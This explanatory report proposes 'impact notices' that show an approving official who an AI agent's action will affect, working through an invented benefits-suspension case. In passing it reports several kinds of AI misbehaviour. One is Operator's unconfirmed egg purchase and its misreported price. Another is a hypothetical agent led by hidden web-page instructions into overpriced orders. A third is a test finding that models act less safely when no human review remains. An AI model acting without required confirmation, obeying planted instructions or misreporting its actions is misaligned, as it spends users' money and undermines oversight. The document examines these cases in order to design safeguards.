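In 2022 the White House published a non-binding blueprint that called for notice of automation in every sector. One of its arguments was that explanations let experts check whether a recommendation is reasonable before they act on it. The argument for impact notices is much the same, but the blueprint focused more on the reasons for a decision than on its effects. It also cited credit law, which requires lenders who refuse someone credit to tell them why afterward.

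California's privacy regulator has adopted rules on "pre-use notices", and businesses must comply from January 1, 2027. Before a business uses automated technology to make a significant decision about someone's finances, housing, education, job or healthcare, it must explain to that person what the technology is for, how it works and what rights they have, including any right to opt out. A business can give everyone the same notice, and it doesn't have to estimate how the decision will affect each person. The rules don't cover public agencies.

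Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have required notice before a consequential decision, and reasons and an appeal after an adverse one. The legislature delayed it until June 30, 2026 and then, as Gaikwad and colleagues note, replaced it in May 2026. Anyone who still cites Colorado as a model of advance notice is therefore citing duties that never took effect.

### A duty that nobody can invoke

North Carolina's Responsible Use Framework directs state agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, according to Gaikwad and colleagues, who interviewed nine members of the state's AI Leadership Council and read 49 AI policy documents from 19 states. By its own terms, the framework creates no enforceable right. If an agency forgets to notify a family, the agency's superiors can complain, but the family can't use the framework to enforce the notice requirement.

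In North Carolina, the rules that help the state keep track of its own AI systems are already in effect, while the AI-specific rules that would let people challenge a decision and have it corrected are still only advisory. The study calls this pattern "visibility-first governance". However, the state's July 2026 roadmap assigns an owner and a date to each missing protection, with work scheduled for 2026 and 2027. The study relies on documents and interviews with council members, so it provides little evidence about whether agencies actually send the notices.

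A rule requiring impact notices would impose a duty on the agency. An affected household could rely on that rule only if the law let the household see the notice later, for example during an appeal.

### A hearing before the payment stops

*Goldberg v. Kelly*, a 1970 US Supreme Court ruling, goes further than any of these AI laws. New York City residents challenged how the city ended their welfare payments. The city gave seven days' notice and let people object in writing, but they could get a hearing only after the money stopped. The Court held that this violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. Before stopping payments, officials had to give timely notice with reasons and hold a hearing with an impartial decision-maker, where recipients could speak, present evidence and question the witnesses against them. The Court's main reason was that an eligible person who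 loses welfare during a dispute may have nothing to live on.

The hearing requirement applies to each termination and must be met beforehand, and the affected person can enforce it in court. Hearings could also establish which of the 10,000 households are eligible, whereas an impact notice could only show the officer an estimate that about half of them probably are.

Hearings are slow and expensive, though, and the Court soon limited the ruling. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it decided that officials could stop disability benefits without first holding a full hearing, partly because those benefits don't depend on financial need. Courts now weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of error, how far extra procedure would reduce that risk, and the cost to the government. Child Benefit isn't reserved for the poorest families either, so an American court might not require a hearing before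 a suspension like HMRC's. Still, HMRC moved closer to *Goldberg* in its second rollout by giving claimants a month to respond before any suspension.

Impact notices could matter in such cases because they quantify the risk of error. A logged notice that predicts thousands of wrongful suspensions would be strong evidence for the households. Some agency lawyers may therefore advise against creating the record.

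A right to a hearing is worth less if nobody can find out how the system works. The White House blueprint describes an older client with disabilities who lost home care paid for by Medicaid, the US health program for people on low incomes. The client's lawyer could not work out why until a witness in court mentioned that the state had adopted a new algorithm.

### The benefits case under each rule

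The table applies each jurisdiction's rule to the benefits agency as if the agency were located there. Under every rule except possibly Article 14, the agency could comply fully and still show its officer only the bare approval prompt.

| Rule | Attaches to | Who is informed | Status in December 2026 | What it would demand in the benefits case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 27 (EU) | System | Regulator, with a public summary | Starts December 2, 2027; later for some older systems | List the affected groups and risks once, before the agent's first use |
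| AI Act, Article 14 (EU) | System | The people overseeing it | Same dates | Let the officer understand, override and stop the agent; on Nannini and colleagues' reading, also document the effects of suspending and of not suspending |
| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | Single decision | Affected person, on request, afterwards | Began August 2, 2026, but may have no effect until December 2027 | Explain a suspension to a household that asks |
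| GDPR (EU) | System and single decision | Mainly the people whose data is processed | In force | Assess the risks beforehand; if no person is meaningfully involved, find a legal basis for automated decisions and tell households the likely consequences |
| Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada) | System, with notice of decisions | The public and the households | In force | Publish an assessment and disclose the automation; at the top two levels, have a person make the final decision |
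| M-25-21 (US federal) | System | Agency officials | In force for federal agencies | Assess the agent before use, oversee it and offer appeals, without having to tell households that it used AI |
| Pre-use notices (California) | Use of a technology for significant decisions | Affected person, beforehand | Businesses must comply from January 1, 2027 | Nothing, because the agency is not a business |
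| AI Act of 2024 (Colorado) | System and single decision | Affected person, before and after | Replaced in May 2026 | Nothing; any current duty would come from the replacement |
| Responsible Use Framework (North Carolina) | Use of AI by state agencies | People whom the AI may affect | In effect, but not enforceable by them | Notify the households, who could not use the framework to insist on it |
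| *Goldberg v. Kelly* (US) | Single action | Affected person, beforehand | Still law, narrowed in 1976 | If the payments are need-based welfare, give each household reasons and the chance of a hearing before its money stops |

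## How would a tool work out whom an action affects?

To show its officer more than a bare approval prompt, an agency would first have to count the people the action would affect. Ordinary database software can already do much of this. It is harder to trace effects on people who aren't in the database, and to do so without building a file on them. No existing tool appears to carry out the whole procedure below, but most of its parts exist separately.

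1. Decide whether the action needs a notice at all.
2. Do a dry run to fix the exact targets, such as the 10,000 payment records.
3. List the people attached to those targets.
4. Follow links from them to third parties, such as landlords.
5. Sort everyone into groups, counting each person once per group.
6. Estimate what will happen to each group, how badly and for how long, and whether anyone can reverse it.
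7. Write the notice, including what the tool could not find out.
8. Tie the approval to the exact action shown, and check again if the action changes.

In practice the first two steps overlap. One of the best reasons to require a notice is that an action affects many people, but it takes a dry run to find out how many. A well-designed tool would let read-only actions through, do a quick dry run of everything else, and then decide whether to require a notice.

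### When to stop

Some agents already use fixed rules to decide when to ask the user for approval. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific computing jobs, an agent can read logs and edit files in the user's project folders without asking. It needs approval to submit a job or to write anywhere else in the user's home directory, partly because a stray edit there could change the agent's own permissions. These rules are easy to check, but they depend on a file's location, not on who relies on it.

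A rule about people needs some measure of harm. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, suggest a rule of thumb:

> Expected harm = chance of failure × exposure × authority × propagation

Exposure is what the affected people or systems stand to lose. Authority is how much the agent can change without a person's involvement, and propagation is how far a mistake spreads before somebody catches it. The total harm is the product of these three factors, summed over every party the action reaches.

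Their example of propagation is an imaginary purchasing agent that reads hidden instructions on a vendor's web page. It places forty orders with that vendor at 20% above the market price before the monthly review, whereas a clerk who misread the same page would have made one bad order.

In the benefits case, suppose that half of the suspensions are wrong and that each wrongly suspended household goes four weeks without its money. If the agent can suspend the whole list without asking, and does so once, the expected harm is 0.5 × 4 × 1 × 1, or two weeks without money per household. Across 10,000 households, that is 20,000 household-weeks. Limiting the agent to a tenth of the list would cut this to 2,000, while letting it process three full lists before anyone checked would raise it to 60,000. Nobody has calibrated the formula, so these results are useful for comparing designs but shouldn't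 be treated as forecasts.

The formula also leaves out harm that doesn't come from a failure. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, points out that a system can cause harm while working as intended, or because somebody misuses it. Ineligible households lose money too, and some will struggle even though the suspension was correct. An impact notice should count these households as affected, but it shouldn't count their suspensions as mistakes.

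The agency could do this calculation once, rather than before every action, and use it to set a few fixed rules, such as requiring a notice for any action that stops payments to more than 20 households. A language model could add notices in cases the rules miss, but it should not be able to cancel a notice.

### The eggs that nobody ordered

The egg purchase that Joshi described is an example of a trigger that failed. In February 2025 a Washington Post writer asked Operator, an early OpenAI agent, to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. According to the writer's account, which the NZ Herald republished, Operator found some for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order. It then switched to Instacart, a grocery delivery service where the writer had a saved credit card, and bought a dozen for $13.19. Delivery, fees and a tip brought the total to $31.43, the amount given in the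 AI Incident Database's *Operator* entry. The writer found out about the purchase from a credit card alert.

OpenAI's rules required Operator to get confirmation before a purchase, but no confirmation prompt appeared, so better wording would not have helped. The company acknowledged the mistake.

This kind of failure was predictable. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) had reported that the model asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it, across 607 test tasks. OpenAI had also tested the model without safeguards on 100 typical requests and found 13 errors. Five were hard to reverse or possibly severe, including an email sent to the wrong person and a medication reminder set for the wrong date.

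Later models are more reliable, though progress has been uneven. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports a confirmation rate of 91%, which OpenAI considers an underestimate, and 100% for financial transactions. OpenAI later found that in coding tasks GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, though it rarely did. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make unauthorized transactions or lose data.

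Even so, test results give a reason not to leave the trigger to the model. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) took records of agents at work, changed one feature of the situation at a time, and tested what 20 models did next. The models were especially likely to act unsafely when the changes concerned oversight or scale (how many people or things the action touched). When the researchers removed any chance to review an action before it took effect, 52.3% of the cases that had been safe became unsafe. So these models often failed to become more careful when they were the last safeguard. Ordinary code should therefore enforce any limit on the number of records.

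Working out whom an action affects is easier in a database than in a web browser. When an agent tries to update 10,000 payment records, the software around it can read the command and block it. When an agent clicks a button on a shopping site, the software may detect only a click. One solution is to control access to something the action requires. If Operator had needed separate approval to use the saved card, clicking "buy" alone would not have spent any money.

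### Why the model shouldn't do the counting

Once the agent in the benefits case has its list, the easiest way to fill in the notice would be to ask the model how many children are affected. The model might well get it right, but the officer couldn't tell if the number was wrong. Operator reported that the eggs cost $19.68, which was nearly $12 too low. In another of the writer's tests, it missed a minus sign and reported that an internet plan cost $13 a month, when the plan actually cost $13 less than the writer's current one.

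To avoid such errors, Wu (2026) proposes in *Never the Number* that a component that can make things up be allowed to influence which question a system answers, but never which value it returns. A language model can help work out what the user is asking. The user then confirms the question, ordinary code turns it into a database query, and the model can phrase the reply. The same question always produces the same query, and if no approved query fits, the system declines to answer.

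For the benefits agency, the query that counts children might look like this:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT c.person_id)
FROM saved_targets t
JOIN children c ON c.household_id = t.household_id;
```

Here `saved_targets` is the list of households from the dry run, and `DISTINCT` stops the query from counting a child twice if two households claim for them. The model can then write the sentence with a blank for the number, and the software can fill in 18,000. That way the model can't change the number while wording the notice.

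Wu extends the principle to agents, so that a model may influence which action the system proposes but never which action it executes. Wu hasn't built a system that takes actions, so this part is untested. Wu did run a question-answering system of this kind for sales staff for about two years, but published no accuracy figures for it.

The principle also can't fix a badly written query. HMRC could have counted its flagged claimants correctly and still suspended payments to the wrong people. Someone who knows the data has to write each query and interpret the result.

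### From changed records to affected people

Some server-management tools preview their changes. Terraform, for example, compares the current setup with the one the engineer wants and lists the differences. MCP Market lists a tool for AI agents, Agent Polis Impact Preview, which intercepts an agent's proposed action, shows the changes it would make, and waits for a person's approval. The listing compares this preview to a Terraform plan.

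For the benefits case, a preview like this would report that 10,000 records would change. To identify the people affected, the tool also needs a map of how the agency's records connect. Payment records link to households, households to their members, and tenancy records to landlords. Staff could draw up this map once and reuse it for every batch. A language model could suggest connections they had missed, such as a nursery that depends on fees from many of the same families, but a person should approve each connection before the tool uses it.

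A dry run also has to catch the effects a change triggers elsewhere. In many systems, changing a payment's status automatically sends a letter or stops a second payment that depends on the first. A preview that covered only the payments table would miss both. It is safer to run the action on a copy of the system that can't send anything out, and record what it would have sent or changed.

Some agents already test actions in a copy of their environment. *DynaDrive-Bench* (2026), a test of AI driving agents in a simulated city, includes a tool called SimAct that takes up to four plans from the agent and runs each one in a copy of the city. The copy contains only what the agent could know, such as typical traffic, and SimAct reports how late the agent would be and how much it would spend. Other designs predict the result instead of computing it in a copy. In an example from *Quo Vadis, World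 Modeling?* (2026), an agent about to click "Purchase" gets a prediction of the page that would follow. Such a prediction might have revealed the price of the eggs, but it could also have repeated Operator's mistake.

Grouping people is also difficult because groups overlap. Wu had this problem with shops that belonged to several categories at once, so some totals had no correct answer. Likewise, one household can rent its home, live in a border district and include a disabled child. A notice can give the size of each group, but adding the sizes together would count some people more than once.

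### The benefits case, worked through

All the figures in this table are invented. They show what the agency's tool might find and where it would look.

| Question | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Which records would change? | 10,000 payments, one per household | Dry run |
| Who lives in those households? | 16,000 adults and 18,000 children | Household records |
| Who is one link away? | 3,100 landlords and 700 carers who live elsewhere | Tenancy and carer records |
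| How many suspensions are probably wrong? | 4,000 to 6,000 | Past reviews of similar lists |
| How long would an eligible household wait for its money? | Around four weeks | Past reinstatements |
| How soon might hardship begin? | About 12 days for the 2,500 households with no recorded earnings | Dates of past requests for emergency help |

The tool counts 3,100 landlords for the 4,300 households with a tenancy on file, because some landlords own several of the homes. It can't count landlords for the other 5,700 households, some of which own their homes and some of which rent without telling the agency. The 700 carers are only those who have registered, which probably leaves out a grandmother who looks after the children three days a week.

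The 12-day estimate is the weakest figure. Suppose that among earlier households without recorded earnings, half of those who asked for emergency help did so within 12 days of a missed payment. This data leaves out families who borrowed from relatives or skipped meals without telling anyone. The estimate is still useful because 12 days is much shorter than four weeks, and an error of several days probably wouldn't change that.

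*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) measures reversibility as the chance that someone detects a problem in time, multiplied by the chance that they can then repair it. Suppose half of the households whose payments were wrongly suspended prove their eligibility within 12 days, and the agency pays a fifth of those by then. Only one in ten of the affected households gets its money before hardship is likely to begin, even though the agency can reverse the database change in seconds.

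People often disagree about what counts as reversible. For *From Interaction to Impact* (2024), trained annotators labeled the effects of actions in phone apps, such as sending messages and deleting accounts. The first two annotators agreed on reversibility only 55.5% of the time, compared with 77.9% for effects on other users. Separate labels covered how easily someone could undo an action and what remained afterward. After someone cancels an order, for example, the confirmation email may remain. A notice can avoid much of this confusion by describing what the agency can and can't restore, instead of calling the whole action "reversible".

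The officer also needs to know about the alternatives. Like SimAct, the agency's tool could run the same counts for several plans. Suppose that 3,000 households on the list have no current job or recent contact on record, and that past reviews found 10% to 20% of such households eligible. Suspending only those 3,000 would wrongly suspend 300 to 600 eligible households. The agency would continue to pay roughly 1,600 to 3,300 ineligible households, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 if the officer refused the action.

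### The finished notice

> Suspend the next payment to 10,000 households?
>
> **People affected:** 16,000 adults and 18,000 children. Households in border districts are on the list at about twice the usual rate.
>
> **Likely mistakes:** 4,000 to 6,000 of these households, with about 7,200 to 10,800 children, are probably eligible. This estimate comes from past reviews of similar lists.
>
> **Effect:** An eligible household waits around four weeks for its money. 2,500 households have no recorded earnings and may face hardship after about 12 days. The agency can repay the money later, but not undo late fees or an eviction.
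>
> **Also affected:** 3,100 landlords and 700 carers on record.
>
> **If you refuse:** The agency keeps paying 4,000 to 6,000 households that are probably ineligible.
>
> **Narrower option:** Suspend the 3,000 households with no current job or recent contact on record. Expect 300 to 600 mistakes. About 1,600 to 3,300 ineligible households would still get paid.
>
> **Unknown:** Savings, other income, unregistered carers, and landlords with no tenancy on file.
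>
> Suspend all / Suspend 3,000 / Refuse

The number of children in wrongly suspended households depends on the assumption that eligible families are about the same size as the others on the list. The agency could check this against past reviews. It could also check whether its error rate differs between groups, since a single overall range would not show any such difference.

This is far too long for an everyday prompt, but reasonable for a decision about 34,000 people's income. For a small action, such as moving one volunteer's shift, one sentence naming the volunteer would be enough.

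### Making sure the approval still fits

Suppose the officer approves the narrower option, and overnight a new data match adds 400 households to the group. If the agent reruns its search in the morning, it will suspend 3,400 households when the officer was told about only 3,000. The approval therefore has to refer to a saved list of households and a specific change to each record on it.

The instructions for a coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) similarly say that an approval covers only "the scope specified". Software can enforce this by computing a digital fingerprint of the approved list and operation, then comparing it with what the agent is about to run. Terraform has a comparable safeguard. An engineer can save a plan and apply exactly that plan later, but Terraform rejects the plan if its own record of the system has changed since.

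If 30 of the approved households prove their eligibility overnight, the agent should drop them and carry on without a new notice, provided the operation allows this. Adding a household should always require new approval, and so should new evidence that many of the suspensions are wrong. The tool also needs to add up related actions, because an agent could otherwise stay below a limit of 20 households by suspending 19 at a time. The Cumulative Consent Ledger tracks links between an agent's steps for a similar reason.

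### Cost, delay and privacy

With a map of the records in place, the queries would probably take seconds or minutes. Most of the cost is in staff time, first to build and maintain the map and then to read the notices. Darapaneni and colleagues offer a simple model of when a person's review is worth paying for:

> Cost per action = r(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

Here *a* is the share of actions that the agent takes without review, *r* is the cost of reviewing one action, *h* is the expected harm from an unreviewed action, and *β* reflects how quickly errors spread. With an illustrative *β* of 1.5, the lowest-cost policy is to review about a fifth of actions when the harm is a little under a third of the cost of a review, more than nine-tenths when it is 80% of that cost, and all of them when it exceeds that cost. Nobody has measured these values for a real agent.

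Review is clearly worthwhile in the benefits case, since an hour of an officer's time is a small loss compared with 20,000 household-weeks without money. But the agency pays for that hour while the households bear most of the harm, so if the agency counts only its own losses, such as extra phone calls and appeals, it may conclude that the notice isn't worth the delay. This is the practical reason for adding up the harm to everyone the action affects.

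Privacy is the more difficult problem. To find out who would suffer, the tool has to join records that the agency may have had good reason to keep apart. Darapaneni and colleagues discuss *Carpenter v. United States*, a 2018 Supreme Court case about 12,898 location points that police had obtained for one man's phone. Each point revealed little, but together they showed in detail where he had been over 127 days. A table that combined each household's income, landlord, carers and requests for emergency help would be similarly revealing, and a leak could do more damage than some of the actions the table was meant to prevent.

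The officer needs only totals, so the database can join the records internally and give the agent only those totals. The agency can delete the joined table afterward and log the queries, the totals and the approved list. It should also merge very small groups, since a notice that mentions one disabled child in a particular village in effect identifies the child. Even with these precautions, the agency would need a legal basis for using tenancy or carer records in this way.

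A personal agent has less justification for gathering such information. The agent that rearranges volunteers' shifts already has their names and hours, and can tell the organizer who would have to work on Saturday. It could probably produce a fuller notice by searching the organizer's messages for volunteers who have young children or are ill. Most volunteers would presumably object to that more than to an unwelcome shift. The agent should list the volunteers' other commitments as unknown, and the organizer can ask the volunteers about them.

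## What can an impact notice tell the user, and what can it not?

When an agent lists the volunteers' other commitments as unknown, the organizer at least knows what information the agent lacks. Most contents of an impact notice are harder to label because they fall between certainty and guesswork. In the benefits case, software can identify the 10,000 payments exactly, but nobody can predict with much confidence how a missed payment will affect a child ten years later. The table ranks the contents of a notice from best known to least known.

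| Content | Example in the benefits case | Best source | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact targets | The 10,000 payments that will stop | Dry run | The count can be right and the list wrong |
| Direct legal effects | A deadline for sending evidence | Laws and agency rules | The agency may have the household's facts wrong |
| Likely hardship | Missed rent | Outcomes of similar past cases | Much hardship leaves no record |
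| Effects on third parties | A landlord's lost income | Links between records | People respond in different ways |
| Long-run effects | Debt, or distrust of the agency | Long-term studies, where they exist | Results take years and have many causes |

### From exact targets to long-run effects

A dry run can count the targets exactly, even if some of them don't belong on the list. Direct legal effects are nearly as easy to establish, because they are written down. For example, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to flag risky requests for advances, which are early payments to people who have just claimed Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes. DWP's fairness assessment of the model, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), explains that people can ask again after staff decline an advance, and that the refusal doesn't automatically end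 their claim. A notice could confidently include both points. Mistakes at this level usually come from wrong facts about a household, as with the families who came home by ferry.

Estimates based on past cases miss hardship that nobody reports. They also describe a group rather than any one family, so if 20% of comparable households missed a rent payment, the officer still doesn't know which of these households will miss one.

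Effects on third parties also depend on what other people decide to do. The agency may know that 3,100 landlords are about to lose rent, but one may wait a month while another starts an eviction. *Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models* (2026) describes a model that predicts how others will respond to what an agent says, but the researchers tested it only on simulated people, so the results don't show how well it would predict a real landlord's response.

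Long-run effects are the hardest to estimate, but a notice can still list them. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) includes a prompt that makes a language model list people one or two steps removed from a decision and give at least one specific uncertainty for each. In the benefits case, a model given this prompt might point out that families whose benefits were wrongly suspended may stop claiming money they are entitled to. The notice should list this under "unknown" without a percentage, because any figure would be made up.

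### Can a language model forecast the effects?

An agency with no similar past cases could ask a language model to forecast the effects. The best models are now good at forecasting average effects. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the registered plans of economics studies, mostly randomized trials, and asked them to forecast the results. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made 862 forecasts for 21 papers released after its knowledge cutoff. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely an outcome varies between people). Predicting the average effect from the other papers would have given a median error of 0.082.

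If one in five families would miss a rent payment in a normal month, an error of 0.053 standard deviations is about two percentage points, or roughly 40 households out of 2,000. A notice with an error of that size would be accurate enough for most decisions.

The models also estimated their own uncertainty fairly well. Vivalt asked for a range that should contain the result 80% of the time, and for five of the six models, the range contained it between 75% and 83% of the time. Errors were generally larger when the ranges were wider, so a notice that included the range would warn the officer when a forecast was less reliable.

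An agency might not get the same accuracy, however. Vivalt's models read detailed research plans and tended to be more accurate when the plans were longer. An agent about to suspend payments has no such plan. Also, few of the studies found harmful effects, while a notice is mostly about harm.

Older models had a more basic problem with estimating the size of effects. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, tested GPT-4 on 70 US survey experiments with 119,330 participants. Its predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. But according to a commentary by the economist Bickley, the predicted effects were around twice as large as the real ones. An officer could have used GPT-4 to judge which of two plans would do more harm, but not to estimate how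 much harm either would do.

Predicting how an effect differs between groups is harder than predicting the effect itself. *The AI interviewer* cites a project that used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. A notice that compares the harm to two groups has to predict an interaction.

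Behavior may also be harder to predict than opinion. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used three small, older models to simulate 59,508 people in 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment on climate messages. The simulated answers matched the real ones almost as closely as predictions from simple statistical methods did. But the models' estimates of the messages' effects were off by about nine percentage points, compared with about four for the statistical methods. The errors were largest for actions. Belief in climate change was only weakly related to action among real participants, but much more strongly among simulated ones.

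Newer models may have narrowed this gap, but the study is still a good reason not to trust a forecast just because it sounds realistic. A language model can write a convincing account of a family's month without income, but that account may not help anyone estimate how many families will borrow, move or go hungry.

Forecasts are also less reliable when people influence one another, as neighbors and relatives do during a benefits suspension. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) simulated small groups discussing foreign policy, mainly with GPT-4o. The simulated effects had the same direction as those in human groups in five of six comparisons. That makes such simulations promising for deciding what to study, but a notice usually has to give the size of an effect as well as its direction.

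### Asking a model to speak for a group

A tool could also prompt a model to answer as a member of each affected group, such as a single parent in a border district, but current models do this badly.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, the profiles of real survey respondents and compared the models' answers with the real ones. The models exaggerated differences between groups. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% in the models' answers. Sonnet 4.6 misidentified the group with the most extreme view on a question in half of the US comparisons and 72% of the international ones. Larger models were no better. Looking up what similar people had usually said predicted one person's answer at least as well as the models did.

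People with several relevant traits are a particular problem. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, against 15 waves of a large US survey. When a profile had two traits, such as being Black and Republican, the models mostly answered as if it had only one. They tended to ignore race and religion, which had the strongest influence on real respondents' opinions. Telling a model to consider both traits didn't fix this.

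*Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) found nearly the opposite error. Replacing a simulated person's entire demographic identity moved the answers by less than 2% of their error, and not reliably in the right direction. Both this and Chen and colleagues' finding can be true, because models and prompts differ. The gap between two simulated groups in a notice could therefore be far too large or far too small, and the officer would have no way to tell which.

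*Large language models that replace human participants* (2024) compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 identities and found that the models misportrayed groups and understated the differences within them. Progress since then has been less steady than in forecasting experiments. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* describes a large study in which the training that makes models useful assistants also made them worse at imitating people, and the effect grew with each generation of models.

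*SimBench* (2025) found that models simulated specific groups less well than the general population, but the gap was fairly small for groups defined by gender or age. It used questions on which real groups disagreed most, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary questions. A model can still suggest which groups to look at, such as families who fly from one country and return through another, but the numbers for those groups should come from records or from asking people.

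### What an average hides

Numbers from good records can still mislead if the notice combines groups with very different error rates. Suppose the agency has improved its data matching since the earlier batch, and past reviews show that 80% of its flags are now right. The new list again has 10,000 households. The 2,000 in border districts are group B, and the rest are group A.

| | Group A | Group B | All |
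|---|---|---|---|
| Households flagged | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 85% | 60% | 80% |
| Correct suspensions | 6,800 | 1,200 | 8,000 |
| Wrongful suspensions | 1,200 | 800 | 2,000 |
| Share of all households flagged | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Share of all households wronged | 60% | 40% | 100% |

A notice based on the average might read:

> About 80% of these flags are right. Expect about 2,000 wrongful suspensions.

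Both sentences are true. But an officer who assumes that the errors are spread evenly will expect 400 of them in border districts, when there will be 800. Group B makes up a fifth of the households flagged and two-fifths of those wronged. One more sentence would fix this:

> In border districts, 40% of flags are wrong, compared with 15% elsewhere, so 800 of the 2,000 mistakes will be among the 2,000 households there.

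The officer can use that to decide which files to check. If staff have time to check 2,000 files before the payments stop, a random selection would catch about 400 mistakes, while checking group B would catch all 800 in that group.

The split still understates the difference for eligible families, because the agency flags border households more often. Suppose it pays 400,000 households in group A and 50,000 in group B, nearly all of them eligible. About 1,200 eligible households in group A, or 0.3%, lose their payment by mistake. In group B, about 800 do, or 1.6%, which is roughly five times the rate. A notice that covers only the flagged households can't show this, because calculating the rates also requires the number of households the agency didn't flag.

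DWP's assessment of its advances model also compares how often the model flags each group with how often staff then confirm fraud. The model flagged people under 35 more often than people aged 35 to 44, and those flags were more often right. It flagged some other age groups more often too, but those flags were less often right. It was also more likely to flag non-UK nationals than UK nationals, although staff rejected flagged requests from both groups at about the same rate. DWP said it would retrain the model, but concluded that there was minimal concern about discrimination, partly because a person makes every decision and the typical delay for a legitimate request was one day.

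A one-day delay is much less serious than a four-week suspension, so DWP's conclusion may be reasonable for advances. If the same pattern appeared in the benefits case, the notice should state it prominently.

### Groups that don't show up

DWP could measure only one legally protected trait, age, which it can calculate from a date of birth. It asks claimants about other traits in an optional questionnaire and analyses a trait only if at least 70% of people answer, but too few of the people flagged by the model answered. DWP therefore also couldn't examine groups defined by several protected traits, such as older disabled women.

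Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes Amnesty International's complaint that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". The IMA (2026), a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in the UK, was satisfied from the available information that DWP had effective safeguards against unnecessary bias. Neither view supplies the missing data, so a notice for such a system should list the traits that the agency couldn't check. Otherwise, if the notice doesn't mention race, an officer may assume that the agency checked for racial bias and found none.

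Even when an agency has data about ethnicity, religion or health, European data protection law restricts how it can use that data. The agency may have a legal basis for using the data to measure errors and still not be allowed to treat people differently because of it. If group B were an ethnic minority, an officer who read the notice and exempted the whole group could be breaking the law. It would usually be safer to find the cause of the errors, such as missing records of land journeys, and check every household it might affect.

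There is also a case for not showing group error rates to the person who decides individual files. DWP doesn't tell its staff the model's risk rating or that the model made the referral, and it mixes in randomly chosen requests so that staff judge each one on the evidence. An officer who has just read that 85% of flags in group A are correct may look less carefully at an eligible family in that group. Group figures are more useful to whoever approves the whole batch.

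Error rates for small groups are less certain. If the agency has reviewed only 20 flagged households from a group and 12 of the flags were right, its best estimate is that 60% of the group's flags are right, but the true figure could plausibly be between about 39% and 78%. With 2,000 reviews and the same 60% result, the range would be about 58% to 62%. Splitting the data further to find hidden patterns makes the estimates less certain and false alarms more likely. If an agency tests 20 groups that all have the same error rate, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%. A notice should therefore give ranges for small groups, or merge them and say so.

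### Small harms and missing comparisons

Some harm doesn't show up in any single notice. If the agent suspends 50 payments a day, about 10 of them will be in border districts, and four of those will be wrong, compared with two at the average error rate. Nobody could spot the difference in one day's figures, but after 200 working days it adds up to 400 extra mistakes in group B. An agency can make this visible by keeping a running total.

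Telling users the combined effect of many actions is much harder when the actions belong to different operators. Suppose a thousand people each ask their personal agent to book a table at three restaurants and cancel two of them at the last minute. Each person could get an accurate notice that two restaurants will lose one booking each. Together they cancel 2,000 tables, but no diner's agent has access to the total. Only the company that runs the agents, or the restaurants, could count the cancellations.

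A number can also mislead when the notice gives nothing to compare it with. Suppose that 20% of the 10,000 households on a suspension list, or 2,000, ask for emergency help within a month. If 8% of similar households ask for help in a month when they are paid as usual, about 800 of the 2,000 would have asked anyway, and the suspension accounts for only 1,200 requests. Attributing all 2,000 to the suspension exaggerates the harm, and an officer who spots the mistake may stop believing the rest of the notice.

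To make this comparison, the agency needs to know what happens when it doesn't act. It could keep paying a small random sample of flagged households while it checks them. That would cost some money, but the agency would learn how often its flags are wrong and how much hardship the suspensions cause. DWP uses a random control group to test its model, and found the model about three times as good as random selection at finding risky requests.

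How sensible an action looks also depends on the alternatives it is compared with. DWP's assessment compares using the model with doing nothing about fraud and with demanding evidence from everyone before paying any advance. The model looks sensible next to both. In the benefits case, an officer should also see the option of asking the flagged households for evidence while their payments continue.

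### How much should a harm count?

Suppose all of these problems are solved, and the officer knows that suspending the payments will stop 8,000 wrong ones and cut off 2,000 eligible families for four weeks. The officer still has to decide how many wrong payments must be stopped to justify cutting off one eligible family. The table uses three possible values for this weight, multiplying each by 2,000 and subtracting the result from 8,000. A positive result favors suspending.

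| Weight on each mistake | Suspend group A | Suspend group B | Suspend all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5,600 | +400 | +6,000 |
| 3 | +3,200 | −1,200 | +2,000 |
| 5 | +800 | −2,800 | −2,000 |

At a weight of three, an officer who sees only the average would suspend everyone, while one who sees both groups would want to check group B before suspending it. At a weight of five, suspending everyone is wrong, but suspending group A is still worthwhile. The agency's records cannot show which weight is right.

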